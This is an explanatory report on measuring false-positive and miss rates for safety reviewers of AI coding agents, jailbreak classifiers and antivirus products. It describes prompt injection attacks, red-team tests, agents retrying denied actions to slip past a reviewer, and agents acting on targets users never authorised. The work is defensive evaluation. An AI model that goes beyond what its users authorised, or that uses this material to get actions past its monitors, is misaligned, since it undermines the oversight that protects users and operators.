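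OpenAI (2026) describes its settings in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Without approval, agents can view pull requests, inspect the software running on the company's servers, and contact websites on a list of expected ones. Unfamiliar websites require approval, and a few websites are always blocked.

### Telling the reviewer what the user asked for

The reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or tool output. Anthropic also tested a reviewer that saw only the actions, which missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer that also saw the messages, comments and tool output missed more of the dangerous actions Anthropic had collected from real sessions than the auto mode reviewer did.

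More context can make a reviewer worse because some of it is misleading. The agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and the reviewer might accept the argument. A web page the agent has read might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to judge. But a shorter transcript also omits some useful facts. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

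OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, sees tool output and the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning, and can occasionally look up missing information. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, but an attacker's text could also reach it. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions, so it isn't clear which makes fewer mistakes.

Facts about the user's computer and company can also help the reviewer make fewer mistakes of both kinds. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that the reviewer now checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository, and that it receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one could be a leak, so a reviewer that can tell them apart should be less likely to block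 the first or allow the second.

### Checking flagged actions twice

Auto mode's reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, then reconsiders the flagged actions at more length. It blocks an action only if both stages object, so the combined rates are:

Combined FPR = first-stage FPR × share of wrong flags upheld

Combined detection rate = first-stage detection rate × share of right flags upheld

Anthropic's figures (an FPR of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6% for the first stage, 0.4% and 17% for both) show what the second stage does:

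Wrong flags upheld: 0.4% ÷ 8.5% = 4.7%

Right flags upheld: 83% ÷ 93.4% = 88.9%

The second stage therefore upholds about 5% of the flags on harmless actions and 89% of those on harmful ones, although the 89% is based on only about 49 flagged actions. The table shows the effect on 100,000 reviewed actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked | Precision |
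|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8,492 | 93 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 400 | 83 | 17% |

Adding the second stage prevents about 8,100 wrong blocks and causes about ten more misses, or one extra miss for every 780 wrong blocks prevented. By the expected-cost rule, the second stage is worth adding unless a miss does more harm than 780 wrong blocks. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the second stage would prevent about 7,800 wrong blocks for each extra miss.

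Making the first stage less strict would probably have worked less well. Suppose it gave each action a score, and the scores followed the two equal bell curves used earlier. A threshold high enough for an FPR of 0.4% would then reduce its detection rate to about 59%, while the two stages together detect 83%. The longer reasoning evidently makes the reviewer better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

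Using the slower check on every action would take more time and computing power. The first stage clears 91.5% of harmless actions, so only about one in 12 harmless actions needs the slower check. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation. The second stage can't catch anything the first has allowed, so Anthropic tells the first stage to err on the side of blocking.

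Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. The first stage missed 1.8% of them, and the two stages together missed 5.7%. The second stage upheld 96% of the first stage's correct flags in this test, compared with 89% in the test on real dangerous actions.

### Mistakes about consent

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewer had missed and found that the reviewer had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history. The reviewer identifies the force-push but wrongly treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

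The user's consent is often the best reason to clear a flag. The second stage may reject some correct flags because longer reasoning gives the reviewer more opportunity to find a message that looks like consent. It may have done better on the artificial attempts to send data out because they included fewer such messages.

The reviewer's instructions on consent are strict. They treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic has tried changing these instructions further, but every fix it has found does more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more actions that users had requested. Users can help the reviewer by naming exactly what they want changed. The agents Ji and colleagues tested also hit the wrong target much less often when their instructions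 were this specific.

For some actions, Anthropic has since stopped making approval depend on the user's consent. The reviewer is now designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. Someone who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The rule prevents the reviewer from misreading consent, but it also wrongly blocks the action whenever the user did give permission.

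Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which spent two weeks testing the reviewer with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of those attacks, so a separate set that Anthropic never saw gives better evidence of improvement. On that set, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be nearly 8%.

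Anthropic didn't publish an FPR with these results. The extra information may well have made the reviewer more accurate, but a reviewer that simply blocked more of everything could have produced the same improvement. Nor does the 7% replace the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were far more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes. An independent test found much higher rates of both wrong blocks and misses, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

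### Results for OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate AI agent that decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, which Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, Auto-review reviewed 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

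Auto-review accepted 99.1% of the user-approved requests in a March 2026 sample. If all of those requests were harmless, this implies an FPR of 0.9% on reviewed actions. That figure is not directly comparable to auto mode's 0.4%, because the two systems review different mixtures of actions. Only 7.2% of the actions in the snapshot reached Auto-review, so an FPR of 0.9% on those would mean wrongly blocking about 0.065% of all the agent's actions.

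Trębacz and colleagues found that auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. This isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, which comes from real sessions. Auto mode did better on artificial cases than in real sessions, catching 94.3% of the artificial attempts to send data out.

For prompt injection, the detection rate was 99.3% in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Adding categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering reduced it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed the missed cases mainly because they didn't seem serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. Some of the misses may therefore reflect disagreement about which actions are harmful. In a third test, the detection rate was 96.1%, but denying any one action in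 a run counted as a success, which is easier than denying every harmful action.

In a newer test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. When Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together reduced successful attacks by about 69%.

None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with permission checks bypassed. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without help, the test is weak evidence of how many attacks auto mode's reviewer can stop. The published results don't include a false positive rate for auto mode or OpenAI's Auto-review, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

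Auto-review can't stop a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox, because it doesn't review such actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled it into approving commands the user hadn't authorised.

### Similar methods for blocking text

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use several of the same methods, but they block text instead of actions. They are AI models that check conversations with Claude and stop answers that could help someone make a chemical weapon, for example. They are mainly meant to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

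*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early version of its system that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%.

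Sharma and colleagues had made several changes to reduce wrong refusals, including a much longer list of permitted topics. The list works somewhat like an exemption, but it changes the classifier's training examples instead of letting some conversations skip the check. They also recalibrated the thresholds and used more varied training data, so we can't tell how much each change helped. Refusals increased more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so the 0.38% figure understates how often chemists would have noticed the classifiers.

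*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of traffic. The older system classified the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. The new one evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt, because a harmful answer can look harmless without it.

The successor also has two stages. A linear probe, a calculation on the chatbot's internal activity that takes little compute, screens all conversations and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system combines both scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, about one in 110 conversations that reach the second stage ends in a refusal.

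Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. In an earlier experiment with a slightly different setup, pairing a probe with a classifier stopped many more jailbreaks than either did alone. Pairing two classifiers helped much less, presumably because they were often wrong about the same conversations.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. The first figure is the increase in refusals caused by a system that covers chemical weapons, and the second is the share of traffic refused by a system that also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. In their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older kind of system. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' forbidden questions.

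| System | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost relative to older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| Answer judged with prompt | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 3.5% |

The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, so the probe's clearest benefit is that it takes little compute. The final system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but finding one more would have doubled that rate. Some refusals were probably correct, so wrong refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

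### Testing a system before it blocks anyone

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which a new system checks real traffic and records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The trial ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Audit mode for Microsoft's Windows security rules works the same way.

Testing a new reviewer before it can block actions can reduce wrong blocks, because they often have a few common causes that can be fixed in advance. Suppose a company's reviewer would have blocked 50 of 10,000 harmless actions during the test, and 30 of those 50 involved one internal tool. Adding that tool to the trusted list would reduce the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.2% before any employee lost work. As long as the exemption covers only the tool's normal use, the reviewer should miss few additional harmful actions.

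Someone still has to decide which of the recorded blocks were wrong, and harmful actions go through during the trial unless an older system keeps running. A trial can also give a misleading count for AI agents, because a real block would change what the agent does next. Some of the later actions in the log would never have happened, and others would have replaced them.

The same kind of trial is useful when a company changes an existing reviewer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post about Codex, quotes a release note of 13 July 2026 in which OpenAI restored Auto-review's previous policy after "rolling back a prompting regression". It is unclear from the quoted note whether the problem was wrong blocks, misses or both. Testing the new instructions on recorded actions before release might have revealed the problem.

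Operators can keep learning from the logs after blocking begins. OpenAI uses its internal Codex logs to see how often the sandbox blocks network requests or asks for approval, and where its settings still need adjusting. Codex also saves transcripts of Auto-review's decisions, so users can study past traffic before changing their own rules.

### Making wrong blocks easier to recover from

Giving the agent a reason for each denial limits the harm from a wrong block, because the agent can often continue by itself. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Both products also tell the agent not to try to get around the block.

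Suppose a wrong block delays the agent by 30 seconds if it recovers and 20 minutes if it has to wait for the user. If the agent recovers four times out of seven, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the average delay is about nine minutes. If it recovered nine times out of ten, the average would be about two and a half minutes. That would save as much time as reducing the FPR by 72%, without causing the reviewer to miss more harmful actions. The recovery rate for wrong blocks could differ from four in seven, though, because some of the seven denials were probably correct.

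Making wrong blocks easier to recover from can also justify a stricter reviewer. In the example used to choose a threshold, a miss did as much harm as 100 wrong blocks. The best FPR was then 0.12%, at which the system caught 49% of harmful actions. If easier recovery made each wrong block one-tenth as harmful, the best FPR would rise to 1.2% and the detection rate to 77%.

Codex users can also correct a wrong block. According to OpenAI, they can choose a recently denied action from a list and approve one more attempt. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer still checks the new attempt and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. This is much safer than switching to Full Access mode.

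A system can sometimes warn about suspicious material instead of blocking it. In auto mode, a separate scanner checks the material an agent reads for prompt injection. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and still passes the material on, so a false alarm does little harm. If the agent follows hidden instructions despite the warning, the reviewer can still block the resulting action.

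The main risk of letting agents try again is that they may eventually get a harmful action past the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one version is likely to block similar ones. Both companies stop the agent after repeated denials, and OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

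## How can a very low false positive rate be measured?

A tester can estimate a false positive rate by running the system on a clean set, a collection of actions believed to be harmless, and measuring the fraction it blocks. If the rate is very low, the clean set has to be very large, because a small one may not produce any wrong blocks. The estimate also depends on whether the actions really were harmless and how closely they resemble the system's everyday traffic.

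### How many harmless actions are enough?

Suppose a system blocks none of n harmless actions. Its true FPR may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong blocks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a system with no wrong blocks in 1,000 harmless actions probably has a false positive rate below 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless actions with no wrong blocks.

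Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3 ÷ n is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6 ÷ n, so the test needs 46,000 harmless actions instead of 30,000.

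The minimum of 30,000 harmless actions is enough only if the system blocks none of them. One wrong block raises the requirement to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. A system with a true FPR of 0.005%, half the limit, would still fail the 30,000-action test 78% of the time because it would block at least one harmless action.

### Intervals for two published results

When a test does find errors, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. Anthropic's FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls corresponds to about 40 wrong blocks, and the exact interval is 0.29% to 0.54%. Because 0.4% is rounded, the count could have been anything from 35 to 44, which widens the range to 0.24% to 0.59%.

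The miss rate is much less certain. The system missed nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%), and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 220 dangerous actions. Anthropic has few such examples because Claude must first attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone must then notice and label it.

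The reviewer's first stage has a miss rate of 6.6%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 actions. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Repeated runs would measure how consistent the reviewer is, but they wouldn't make the 52 actions more representative.

Confidence intervals account only for chance. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer might well miss more often than the ones in the sample.

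Comparing two versions of a system takes even more data. A tester would need about 55,000 harmless actions per version to reliably distinguish an FPR of 0.4% from one of 0.3% using separate samples. Running both versions on the same actions usually takes fewer, because the tester can focus on the actions where the versions disagree.

### Why actions from one session count for less

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but wrong blocks probably cluster. Forty wrong blocks could come from 40 unrelated mistakes, or from two misunderstandings that each led to 20 similar blocks.

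A standard correction estimates how many independent actions a sample is worth:

Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of actions per session and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same session. If 10,000 actions came from 200 sessions of 50 actions each, and ρ was 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent actions, and the interval around an FPR of 0.4% would widen to roughly 0.2% to 0.7%. Anthropic hasn't said how many sessions or employees its 10,000 calls came from, so nobody outside the company can make this correction.

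*SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a clean set for testing reviewers of AI agents, contains 4,000 real Claude Code actions from 986 sessions, but only 61 users. Five users accounted for 51% of the actions in the larger pool it was sampled from. Its documentation therefore recommends grouping actions by user when calculating a confidence interval. It also warns against treating the share of its actions that a reviewer blocks as that reviewer's false positive rate in real use.

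If a reviewer blocked none of the 4,000 actions in the set, the rule of three would put its FPR below 0.075%. But only 2,110 of those actions would reach auto mode's reviewer, which raises the bound to 0.14%. Counting by user instead limits the share of users who could be affected. Even if none of 61 users had a wrong block, up to about 5% of similar users could still work in a setting where the reviewer keeps making mistakes.

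### Who decides that a block was wrong?

An FPR can be estimated by labelling only the blocked actions, because nearly all real actions are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and a reviewer with auto mode's published error rates checks them all. It would block about 48, and a person could examine each of those by hand. The miss rate is harder to measure this way. About two harmful actions would be among the roughly 9,950 that the reviewer allowed, and a random check of 1,000 of those would find neither about four times in five.

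Some testers avoid labelling by assuming that a whole set is harmless. If a share c of it is actually harmful, the measured rate is:

Measured FPR = (1 − c) × true FPR + c × detection rate

If one in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless actions in a test were actually harmful, a system with a true FPR of 0.01% and a detection rate of 90% would have a measured FPR of 0.10%. Nine in ten of its apparent false positives would be correct blocks. A system that caught more of the hidden harmful actions would have an even higher measured FPR. The share of harmful actions in the test therefore has to be much lower than the FPR that the tester wants to measure.

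Even a set that researchers build themselves can be considerably contaminated. Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026), in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, dropped 12 of 550 supposedly harmless agent runs after an AI model screened them. *SWE-BENIGN* calls its actions benign, but its harm-label columns are still empty.

User approval is another convenient substitute for a label, but it can be wrong. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The 0.9% FPR implied for OpenAI's Codex reviewer assumes that every request users approved was harmless. If one in 1,000 was harmful and the reviewer caught 90% of those, correct denials would account for only 0.09 percentage points of the 0.9%, so the estimate would still be roughly right. But if the true FPR were 0.01%, the same error would raise the measured rate to about 0.1%, ten times the true value.

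Relying on approvals can also make the FPR look too low. Users sometimes refuse harmless requests, which then drop out of the sample. These may be the ambiguous requests that an automated reviewer is also most likely to block.

An AI model can label far more actions than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the reviewer. If both misread a request, the model will record a wrong block as correct. Anthropic used a model to grade the flagged sessions in its comparison of auto mode with manual approval, but its announcement doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades.

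### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or scope often wasn't. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one vague prompt, the user mentions only that a stale job "could use attention". The prompts also vary in how many things they could refer to and whether the work affects shared systems.

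A fixed rule used details such as the ticket number and the owner to determine which targets the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each task once in an isolated environment with auto mode on, and made 253 attempts to change something in total. In the table, any action on an unauthorised target counts as harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
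| Allowed | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The false positive rate was 19.8% and the miss rate was 81.0%. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sent to its classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of harmful actions and 19.8% of harmless ones, so blocking at random would have worked about as well. But the results differed greatly between tasks. Auto mode did much better than chance on job cancellations, where it blocked 15 of 32 harmful actions and 6 of 57 harmless ones. Service restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 wrong blocks, partly because the agent retried blocked commands individually and each retry counted as another action.

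Ji and colleagues accounted for this kind of clustering by treating each prompt as a group when they calculated their intervals. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%.

Labelling the actions mostly meant applying the rule, but the labeller, Claude Opus, comes from the same company as the reviewer. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Opus on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. This small change understates the uncertainty, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

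### Why 0.4% and 19.8% can both be correct

A system's overall FPR is an average over all the harmless actions it reviews, so it depends on how many are hard to judge. Suppose 1% of ordinary harmless actions are as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and the reviewer blocks 20% of these but only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall FPR is about 0.4%. If a tester used only the ambiguous actions, the same reviewer would have an FPR of 20%.

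Even within AmPermBench, the FPR ranged from 9.2% for work on low-impact systems to 34.8% for work on high-impact ones, such as those in production. Auto mode was stricter when more was at stake, but it still missed 74.7% of harmful actions on high-impact systems, compared with 88.1% on low-impact ones.

The two miss rates also come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions were accidents in employees' real sessions, while AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, and that nobody should use their results to predict performance on ordinary traffic. They tested one AI model on invented tasks, with a version of auto mode from April 2026.

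A developer whose agent mostly edits code and runs tests should expect a false positive rate closer to 0.4%. A team that often asks agents to clean up shared servers, without saying exactly what to remove, should expect many more errors of both kinds.

### Do harmless tasks still get finished?

Researchers can also measure over-blocking by giving an agent harmless tasks and comparing how many it finishes with and without the security controls. This shows how much wrong blocks hinder the agent, which a count of them doesn't. In AmPermBench, service restarts had the most wrong blocks, yet the agent completed 19 of the 32 restart tasks safely with auto mode and 14 without permission checks. The gain could be chance, since each task ran only once per setting, but the agent evidently recovered from many of the blocks.

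*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 89 ordinary command-line tasks, running each task three times per setting. The strictest setting allowed connections only to listed websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges. The models weren't told about the restrictions and encountered them as ordinary errors.

Every model's success rate fell under this setting, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%, while the cost of attempting all 89 tasks rose only from $13.28 to $15.41. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in success, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but its cost rose from $46.20 to $123.49. Measuring only success rates would have missed most of the effect on Grok.

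Some of the lost tasks don't indicate a fault in the controls. Seven of the 89 tasks (7.9%) were impossible under the strictest setting because they required something it prohibited. These could account for Grok's entire loss. They count as over-blocking only if the organisation would want an agent to do such work.

Some apparent failures came from mistakes in the tests. The program that checked one task rejected every solution produced under the strictest setting, but after Davidovich and colleagues repaired it, 80.6% passed. A second repair raised another task's success rate from zero to 19.4%. Together, these errors exaggerated the average loss by at most about 1.1 percentage points.

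*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to six coding agents, all using the same AI model, with individual controls switched on and off. It measured what share of checks on the legitimate work passed and what share of planted attacks succeeded.

| Control switched on | Change in legitimate checks passed | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | −34.0 points | −7.5 points |
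| Network isolation | −24.5 points | −56.3 points |
| List of permitted commands | −1.5 points | −48.1 points |
| List of prohibited commands | +5.2 points | −40.4 points |

Checks that needed the network accounted for 161 of the 162 passes lost under network isolation, while checks on local code were practically unaffected. An organisation whose agents rarely need the network would lose far less than 24.5 points.

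Prohibiting dangerous commands increased the number of legitimate checks passed because the tasks contained attacks. In one attack, the agent copied a secret key into a report, which made the report fail its quality check. Blocking the copy let the report pass. The benefit of stopping attacks can therefore hide some of the damage from wrong blocks, so a test meant to measure only over-blocking should use tasks without attacks, as Davidovich and colleagues did.

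Task completion is also too crude to measure a very low FPR. A reviewer with an FPR of 0.4% would wrongly block something in about 18% of tasks with 50 reviewed actions each. If the agent failed to recover in one in ten of those tasks, its success rate would fall by less than two percentage points. Chance could easily cause a difference that large in a test with 267 runs per setting, like the one by Davidovich and colleagues.

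### Changes after deployment

An FPR can change after a system goes into use, even if the system doesn't, because its users and their work change. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on its own employees. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in an update dated 22 October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week. Many of the new users will do work that Anthropic's employees rarely do.

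Anthropic has also changed the reviewer, so the current version could wrongly block more or fewer actions than the version with the published rate. The AmPermBench results may be out of date for the same reason.

An operator can rerun the same clean set whenever the system changes. Since the actions are identical, any lasting change in the FPR must come from the system. But an old clean set won't contain the commands and tools that users have adopted since, so the operator also needs to check blocks from recent traffic. The number of blocks alone isn't enough, because an attack would also increase it.

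The lower the FPR, the longer it takes to notice a change. Suppose a system reviews 10,000 harmless actions a day. If its FPR doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, wrong blocks would rise from about 40 a day to 80, which an operator could spot within a day. If it doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%, wrong blocks would rise from one a day to two, and the operator would need about ten days of data to have a good chance of telling the increase from luck. Relying on complaints could take much longer, because users may never hear about a wrong block that their agent worked around.

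## How do endpoint security tests count false positives?

Several independent laboratories regularly test endpoint security products on both malware and harmless software. Each product keeps the same settings for both, and both results affect its rating, so a vendor can't get a good rating by making its product flag almost everything. The laboratories differ in how they choose harmless software and count mistakes, and a product can have a perfect record in one test and the worst record in another.

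### How AV-Comparatives counts false alarms

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 consumer antivirus products. In March 2026, the laboratory tested each product with its default settings on 10,000 recent malware samples, then scanned and ran a set of clean files in the same way. The laboratory counted a sample as missed if the product didn't prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time.

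AV-Comparatives counts several alarms on the same application as one, according to its appendix *Details of False Alarms* (2026). It doesn't count alarms on cracks, licence key generators or similarly dubious tools, and it removes files that nobody seems to use any more.

The appendix also estimates how many users each false alarm would affect, on a scale from level 1 (probably fewer than 100) to level 5 (hundreds of thousands or millions). These estimates don't change the rating, so an alarm on an obscure tool counts as much as one on a popular program.

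A product can have up to ten false alarms without penalty. Its award drops by one level for 11 to 20 false alarms, two levels for 21 to 40, and three levels for more than 40, unless it is already at the lowest level. Eight of the 20 products got a lower award in March because of false alarms.

### Did more false alarms bring better protection?

The number of false alarms ranged from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with an average of 14. The table shows ten of the products. The awards, from best to worst, are Advanced+, Advanced, Standard and Tested.

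| Product | False alarms | Malware protection rate | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 2 | 99.97% | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 3 | 99.93% | Advanced+ |
| Trend Micro | 8 | 99.09% | Tested |
| Avast | 9 | 99.97% | Advanced+ |
| Fortect | 10 | 99.95% | Advanced+ |
| McAfee | 14 | 99.97% | Advanced |
| F-Secure | 19 | 99.98% | Advanced |
| Sophos | 19 | 99.59% | Tested |
| K7 | 24 | 99.59% | Tested |
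| Panda | 54 | 99.17% | Tested |

Products with more false alarms generally missed more malware. The 11 products with ten or fewer false alarms missed a median of six malware samples, while the nine with more than ten missed a median of 41. F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate, but they stopped only one more sample than Kaspersky and had 17 more false alarms.

This doesn't contradict the tradeoff between detection and false positives, because these are different detectors, not one detector at different thresholds.

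The tradeoff between false alarms and missed malware may be visible among products that share an engine, the part that recognises malware. Fortect, F-Secure and TotalAV all use an engine made by Avira. Fortect had ten false alarms and missed five samples, while F-Secure and TotalAV each had 19 and missed two. All ten applications that Fortect wrongly flagged were among the 19 that the other two flagged, as you would expect if F-Secure and TotalAV used the same detector with a lower threshold for flagging. But different lists of trusted software could produce the same pattern, and a difference of three missed samples could be luck.

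Different engines also make some of the same mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged an application listed as Thinkgrinder, and those 15 use at least eight different engines. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file as malicious when five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, a rule that could therefore mislabel some harmless files.

### Why these counts aren't false positive rates

Neither AV-Comparatives document gives the size of the clean set. Panda's 54 false alarms would be 0.54% of 10,000 files but 0.0054% of a million. Even the number of files wouldn't be quite enough to calculate a false positive rate, because the laboratory counts affected applications rather than affected files.

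The counts are still useful for comparing products in the same test. All the products were tested on the same clean set, so Panda's false positive rate was 27 times Kaspersky's, whatever the size of the set. Smaller differences are more likely to be due to chance. If false alarms are independent, a product with ten in this test could plausibly average anywhere from about five to 18 in similar tests. Fortect, with ten, and McAfee, with 14, could easily have the same underlying rate, although only McAfee lost an award level.

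The most damaging false positives are the least likely to appear in such a test. AV-Comparatives says vendors usually put very common files on a list of trusted software, or notice and fix mistakes about them very quickly. A test run in a given week would probably miss an error like McAfee's in 2010, which lasted less than a day.

### SE Labs gives popular software more weight

SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) covers 11 home products. Between April and June, the British laboratory tested each one with 100 attacks and 100 legitimate programs and websites. It downloaded the programs from their developers' sites where possible, because other download sites sometimes add adware that a product would be right to flag.

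A product earns two points for allowing a legitimate program without bothering the user, and loses two for calling it malicious and blocking it. It gets a score in between if it labels the program "unknown" or "suspicious", or asks the user what to do. SE Labs' *How to test for ‘false positives’* explains that products rarely call a legitimate program malicious and more often give one of these less definite responses. A test that counted only malicious verdicts would miss products that constantly ask the user what to do.

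SE Labs then multiplies the score by a number from one to five, depending on how popular the program is. Wrongly blocking a program in the most popular category turns a gain of ten points into a loss of ten, a difference of 20 points. In the least popular category, the difference is four points.

A product that neither detects nor stops an attack scores nine points lower than one that blocks it completely, because it loses five points for the compromised computer instead of earning four. Wrongly blocking a very popular program therefore lowers the score about twice as much as missing an attack, and wrongly blocking an obscure one lowers it less than half as much. These weights apply to a test in which half the items are attacks, and they aren't estimates of the harm each error would do in an office.

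The weights had a large effect on the ranking. Malwarebytes stopped 99 of the 100 attacks but blocked three legitimate items. It lost nine points for the missed attack and 52 for the wrong blocks, and finished ninth of 11 with an AA award. Scanguard missed six attacks but allowed every legitimate item, so it ranked higher and received the top award, AAA.

Webroot lost 20 points for one wrong block, the penalty for blocking a program in the most popular category. However, the report's breakdown of the 100 items lists none in that category, and it implies a maximum of 640 points, while SE Labs used 680. The exact weight of each item is therefore uncertain.

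SE Labs gives the size of its clean set, so anyone can calculate a false positive rate. Malwarebytes wrongly blocked 3% of the legitimate items and Webroot 1%. In SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), all six products allowed every legitimate item, and SE Labs concluded that false positives weren't an issue. By the rule of three, any of the six could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3% on similar software.

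### Should a false alarm on a rare file count?

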